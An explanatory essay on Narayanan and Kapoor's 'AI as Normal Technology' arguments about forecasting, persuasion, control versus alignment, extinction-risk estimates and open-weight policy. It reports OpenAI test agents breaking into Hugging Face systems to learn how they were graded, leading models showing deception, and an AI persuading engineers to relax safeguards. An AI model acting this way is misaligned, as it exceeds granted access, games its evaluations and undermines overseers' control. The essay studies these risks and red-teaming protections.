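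Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards very fast calculation, and few real-world tasks do. When a job does need superhuman speed, as controlling a nuclear reactor does, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in control of the whole. They argue that in many other tasks people are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly random. In the keynote, Narayanan gave the example of forecasting the weather precisely a year ahead, which is practically impossible for any person or machine because weather is chaotic. He thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits.

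Critics respond with the example of protein structure prediction. Accuracy had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold, an AI system, raised it to about 90%. Neither slow human reactions nor randomness explains the earlier plateau. AI systems now also prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for years. In both fields, people had reached the limit of human ability rather than the limit of what was possible, and nobody could have known this beforehand from the experts' performance.

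In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that would count against their idea if they failed. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools", at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They were unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience. The prediction about persuasion matters more to their argument about control. They say control is much more tractable if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern.

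Scott Alexander also criticized this part of the argument. He wrote that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded getting the best possible Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. He therefore saw no reason to think human forecasters are anywhere near the limit of possible accuracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had assumed the biological view of ability that they reject. They never meant that a savanna-dweller could predict an election. Nor do they think the irreducible error is fixed, since better polling makes better forecasts possible, and AI might help train the forecasters. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, gains little from enormous amounts of computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can reach nearly the best possible accuracy. This answers the point about evolution, but the claim about computation remains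 a guess that can be checked by seeing how well AI systems forecast.

#### Forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly compares language models' forecasts with people's. In spring 2026, it found that the models were more accurate than the median member of the public but still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. A straight-line projection showed the models matching superforecasters by mid-2027.

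Those figures are consistent with the prediction. Even a tie would not refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor said AI would not pull meaningfully ahead, and they were comparing it with teams that use tools. The institute's questions also cover much more than geopolitics. But if the best forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can know, the models' progress should slow as they approach that level. A gap that closes in about a year shows little sign of slowing, and the figures predate the stronger models that companies released in the autumn.

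#### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to Narayanan's case. Critics cite a 2025 controlled study in which GPT-4 tailored its arguments to each person and was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates.

A debate may not be the right test, however. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to persuasion tests in which participants lost nothing by being persuaded, such as asking whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. People also lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor were also unconvinced by tests in which participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity of their own accord, so such a result is weak evidence that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

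So the debate study doesn't test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, and a direct test would be hard to run ethically. Critics point to suicides that people have linked to long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are much closer to the harm in question, but they don't show whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a skilled human manipulator.

The wording may also be too narrow for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control, because ordinary persuasion is relevant to that argument too. To get a safeguard relaxed, an AI would have to persuade an engineer or a manager, who might agree because it would save time or please a customer. That person would not obviously be acting against their own interest.

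### Why he looks for safety outside the model

Narayanan's preference for outside safeguards began with the simpler problem of people misusing AI. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), he and Kapoor argued that nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone, because safety depends on who is using it and for what.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might remind an employee of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model has no access to it. A model that refused every email of this kind would have to refuse to write emails at all, including honest marketing. The 2025 essay extends the example to a whole attack, which a criminal splits into tasks that each look innocent, and only the criminal's own software contains the information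 that connects them.

People can still use a truthful model to mislead others. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Someone could have a truthful model summarise real news and then add the misleading context by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where the harm would happen, such as in the recipient's email filter.

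Narayanan and Kapoor apply the claim mainly to misuse, and think it holds less strongly for accidents and other failures. They also grant that some material is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives such exceptions more weight. It argues that some precautions work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so blanket rules are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor never said that aligning models was useless.

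An AI that goes wrong by itself is a different case, because no criminal is hiding the context. For this case, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the way organisations adopt technology. They discuss the field's best-known thought experiment, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. In the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a system would have to prove itself on smaller jobs long before anyone gave it that much power. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

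A deceptive system might pass small tests and misbehave only once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and think defenders have the advantage because they can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to catch deception.

They also expected the market to reward caution, since badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying. They cited self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and came to lead the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and headed for closure, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is easy to trace to a company, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that social media had gone differently, partly because its harms are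 hard to trace to a particular product. They also left military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about who holds power.

In the keynote, Narayanan went further and argued that alignment can distract people from the real choice of whether to hand over control at all. Some safety researchers imagine AI systems that own and run companies, and ask how to align them. He thinks a world in which AI hires and fires people would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy even if every system were perfectly aligned, so people should refuse to build it. This is a good reason to want control, but it isn't evidence that companies under competitive pressure will keep it.

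### Does control need a breakthrough?

By May 2026, some critics accepted much of what Narayanan and Kapoor said about work, including that the labour market of 2035 would probably still be recognisable. But they rejected the claim that people can keep control of advanced AI without major technical progress.

The critics argue that companies racing one another have a reason to release systems that make mistakes if doing so keeps them ahead. A company that fears a careless rival may even rush for the sake of safety. A system could be dangerous even if it failed only once. The critics also doubt that AI will have to earn trust in small jobs first, since armed forces already use it. And some people will give an AI destructive goals on purpose. In 2023 an anonymous developer set up a bot called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It only produced some menacing posts, but the critics ask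 what a much more capable model would do with the same instruction.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a decent answer to the last point, because safeguards outside the model don't depend on its goals or on who chose those goals. They have less to say about the race. In September 2025 they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and required no scientific breakthrough, but much of their confidence rested on companies making the effort.

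### The Hugging Face incident and the revised view

In 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them.

Security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, while safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the safety researchers thought that the agents had done something their makers did not want, and that alignment will only get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. On this view, more capable agents would cause more frequent and more damaging incidents.

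Kapoor and Narayanan call the incidents "primarily a security story". They say known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI had not used them. They also object to treating any rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. They argue that this comes from assuming an endless list of things such an agent might do, and that it would be more useful to name the particular dangers and defend against each. They put cyberattacks first, because agents can carry them out without human help, and also name biological and military risks.

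They also admit three mistakes in their essay. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, so they failed to foresee how quickly it could improve at a particular skill such as hacking. In 2025 they had emphasised how AI helps defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. They now think it plausible that AI agents will give attackers the advantage, and they want urgent action before anyone is certain.

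The admission about testing matters because Narayanan and Kapoor had held that risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a system must prove reliable before anyone trusts it with power. OpenAI was still running that kind of test on these agents, and had not deployed them to do a job, when they took access that nobody had given them. If an agent can do harm during testing, the tests need strong safeguards of their own.

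Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that extra money and effort would do more good in control than in alignment. The incident gives them limited support, since OpenAI had not used cheap and familiar precautions. *The Loss of Control Playbook (2025)*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, adds some support from the other camp by warning that malfunctions might still happen even if researchers solved alignment. But a failure of control doesn't rule out a failure of alignment. The agents would not have needed containing if they had behaved as their makers intended, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the incident has lessons for both control and alignment.

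They also say the incidents support their view that AI's dangers grow without sudden jumps. People discovered the rogue agents while the agents were still bad at hiding and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* sorts scenarios by how severe and lasting they are, from "deviation" up to "strict" loss of control, and these incidents look mild on that scale. The early warning is some reason for comfort, but investigators are most likely to find the agents that hide badly, so we can't tell from the known cases how many others hid well.

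The remaining disagreement is about much stronger systems. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, was far more pessimistic when speaking for himself in November. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He also argues that people would have very little chance of controlling such a system even if its makers trained it entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, we can learn little about the safeguards people will eventually need from those that would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in.

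Narayanan still puts resilience ahead of alignment. That same month Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described alignment as "only one part" of a broad set of defences, with resilience at the centre. But he and Kapoor no longer describe control as easy. In April 2025 they wrote that staying in control would take neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They now say control "is not a solved problem" and needs new research as agents improve, though they are "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace if companies and governments invest enough.

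## What does he want governments to do, and why not act on estimates of extinction risk?

By 2024, estimates of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity had become part of the policy debate. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put it at only 15%. That July, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should not base policy on such figures. They object to a government restricting people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify to the people affected, but they don't mind people making these forecasts or companies using them.

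### Three ways to support a probability

Most forecasters justify a probability with past cases. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

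A reliable model of what causes an event can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. But physics can't predict what AI companies will invent or how governments will respond. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroid impacts, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control such an AI.

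That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers", as Narayanan and Kapoor call it. Their main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. They gave these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
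|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of an AI expert near the top of one group and a superforecaster near the bottom of the other differed by a factor of at least 100. Few people changed their minds, and the reasons they gave were the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The Forecasting Research Institute found an even wider gap in a later study of 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

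It would help to know which forecasters to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot settle this for very rare events. They imagine a forecaster F who always reports the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below a floor ε of 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a fraction ε of events. On those events F's expected logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, is better by an amount of order ε, so F's average lead over all events is of order ε². Luck moves an average over N forecasts by about √(0.1/N). F's lead becomes visible only when that is much smaller than ε², which requires roughly

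N ~ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts.

With the Brier score, it takes about a trillion questions, assuming that F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and something like 100,000 would be enough. The tournament had only 172, so the conclusion holds either way.

Results from the tournament also support it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the first 38 questions to resolve and found no correlation between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. But the results weaken another claim in the 2024 essay, that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the domain experts.

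### Can a government avoid estimating?

Critics reply that a government that declines to restrict AI is also judging the risk, only more vaguely. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves, as when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented under the essay that when nobody knows how large the danger is, policies should also work if it turns out to be large.

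The critics add that forecasts are useful because they change with the evidence. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still contradicting one another. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts like this and forecasts of AI's economic effects, but they doubt that evidence about extinction arrives in the same way.

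The main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as worried people being drawn to the field, and deliberately leave out reasons why they might underestimate it. They say that those who want to limit other people's freedom must justify doing so. This is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about whether the forecasts are accurate. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering the public without its consent could equally ask the companies to prove otherwise.

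In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the essay's assumptions are wrong. They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger. They want more public money for research on questions such as how criminals actually use AI, and want companies to report harmful incidents.

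### Resilience and nonproliferation

Their central policy is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm from any source, adapt and recover. Nonproliferation is the attempt to keep dangerous AI in few hands, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software companies dealt with the internet's early worms by paying people to report flaws, testing their code automatically and getting better at distributing repairs. Nobody restricted access to computers. Anyone has long been able to download automatic tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match, but defenders have gained more than attackers because they have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was rough, and that 15-year-olds could at one point bring down leading shopping sites. They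 now want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to look for their own weaknesses.

For biological weapons, they want defences at the stages after an attacker has obtained information but still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can require better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also work against an attacker who never used AI.

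Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would concentrate the market in fewer companies. If thousands of products relied on one company's model, an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if someone leaked the model, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defences.

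Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would be useful whether or not superintelligence is coming. One exception is their proposal that governments cautiously encourage open-weight models, because such models spread power and help defenders. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so this proposal doesn't meet their own standard of being safe if their assumptions are wrong.

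### Open-weight models and licences

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging an open-weight model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people could already do without it. If a model explains something about bioweapons that a search engine also finds, its marginal risk is small. This test keeps people from blaming AI for every harm in which someone might use it. But the result depends on the baseline. If officials compare each new model only with the last one, every release can look harmless while the total danger grows considerably.

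They oppose licences for building or distributing powerful models on similar grounds. Criminals could ignore the requirement. Honest developers would bear the cost, and large companies would face less competition. Fewer outside researchers would also have the deep access to models that safety work needs. They would rather regulate how people use AI in areas such as medicine, though they support some rules for developers, such as transparency requirements.

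### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest things he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI will be improving itself by 2028, the kind of estimate Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal because it can pose new dangers that even its developers did not foresee. He thought this justified "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

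Narayanan and Kapoor replied later in May 2026 in an essay for the Knight Institute. They agreed that attackers don't have to wait for the slow diffusion that delays AI's economic effects. But they thought Thompson had left "extraordinary" vague, so they proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that has not yet happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
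- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild, and export controls on chips as modest. Licensing that covered open-weight models would need a much stronger justification. They fear that governments would keep extending such powers, and ask supporters of these policies to say in advance where they would stop.

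They cite US controls on encryption as a warning. The government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Nuclear weapons were easier to control because they require enriched uranium, and AI has no equally scarce ingredient.

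The three marks are useful, but some resilience policies have them too. A law requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders would be precautionary and would burden firms that had done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden is small compared with the harm screening might prevent. They would probably be right, but that comparison requires a rough judgement of how likely the harm is, so they cannot keep estimates out of policy altogether.

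Narayanan and Kapoor say governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they concede that the US federal government is not known for being good at this. A president can restrict a few AI companies with much less effort, which explains the appeal of nonproliferation. But the difficulty of building resilience is also a problem for their own proposal, which depends on a government becoming more competent in time.

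### How the two policies look in late 2026

The case for nonproliferation depends heavily on how long it can keep a dangerous ability scarce. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). An American ban on open-weight releases would therefore gain little time unless Chinese developers stopped releasing them too.

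The dispute that followed Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was largely about who may build, copy and distribute AI, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that release such models. Sanctions could deter American businesses from using a model, but would hardly deter a criminal who had already downloaded it. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Anthropic says it has never advocated one, though it worries about open-weight models with dangerous capabilities.

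In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months, and argues that this lead would give their developers time to warn people and prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that early access could help defenders if they use the time to strengthen their systems.

Defenders can use AI to find software flaws much faster than they can repair them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Many of the reports may be recent or minor, so the count doesn't show how much danger remains. Still, it points to a weakness in the comparison with older tools, because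 finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a repair and users have installed it.

These figures make restrictions look inadequate as a main defence, but they also make a short delay more valuable than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed in their 2025 essay. The two have since moved somewhat in this direction. In May 2026 they accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and in September, after the Hugging Face break-in, they called for AI companies to be liable for harm.

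### The safe harbour letter

Outside researchers could help find dangers in AI models, but many risk punishment for trying. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues explained the problem in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* and published an open letter to AI companies. To test whether a chatbot will produce harmful material, researchers have to ask for it, which the terms of service usually forbid. The company can close their accounts, often with no right of appeal, or sue them under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections. These rules mainly discourage honest people, because criminals ignore them.

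The letter asked companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies would still have to tell researchers from criminals posing as them, and Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent reviewers could help. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

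OpenAI extended its legal protection to some safety research after seeing an early draft. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects businesses with people who hunt for software flaws, launched a voluntary framework for companies to promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI chooses the members of its testing network, and Anthropic wants researchers to notify it before they publish a flaw.

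The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's legal chief says the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. As of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on safe harbours. They find this disappointing because the proposal costs little and people on both sides of the argument about superintelligence support it.

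### Common ground with *AI 2027*

The supporters include the *AI 2027* scenario team. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and failed to find any. That November the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with 11 points of agreement.

Both teams agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would have failed if companies built and deployed such systems within ten years. Both teams thought AI might soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks yet still be unable to book a flight reliably by the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would not be discovering new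 science independently by early 2029, a forecast that already looks too cautious in mathematics.

Both teams want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check them, and governments to hire people who understand AI. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should give current AI independent control of critical systems. They also think governments should watch for secret, rapid AI self-improvement inside a company, because it would be dangerous.

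The *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone will create it in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The two teams also disagree about whether outside safeguards would still work on much stronger systems. None of the 11 points covers licences or open-weight models, on which the teams' different fears lead to opposite policies.

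### Objections to the word "normal"

Both teams also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help. They recommend training workers, publishing government data and clarifying the law where uncertainty holds businesses back. For example, after American regulators set clear rules for small drones in 2016, registrations rose quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would also strengthen support for people who lose their jobs, and consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

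In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given on 23 November, Watters (2026) agrees that people who predict AI doom exaggerate what AI can do, but objects that calling AI normal makes its spread seem inevitable, as one more step in technological progress. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America while engineers presented their work as neutral. Watters also asks what changed between *AI Snake Oil* and the later essay, and suspects that people have become used to the industry's false promises.

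Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in their 2025 essay, where they explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. They also warn that AI could worsen inequality, working conditions and surveillance, and they attribute these dangers to people and organisations pursuing their own interests. They compare the dangers to the exploitation of workers in the Industrial Revolution, so they do not use "normal" to mean harmless. But they mostly ask how society can adopt AI well, while Watters wants people to feel free to refuse it.
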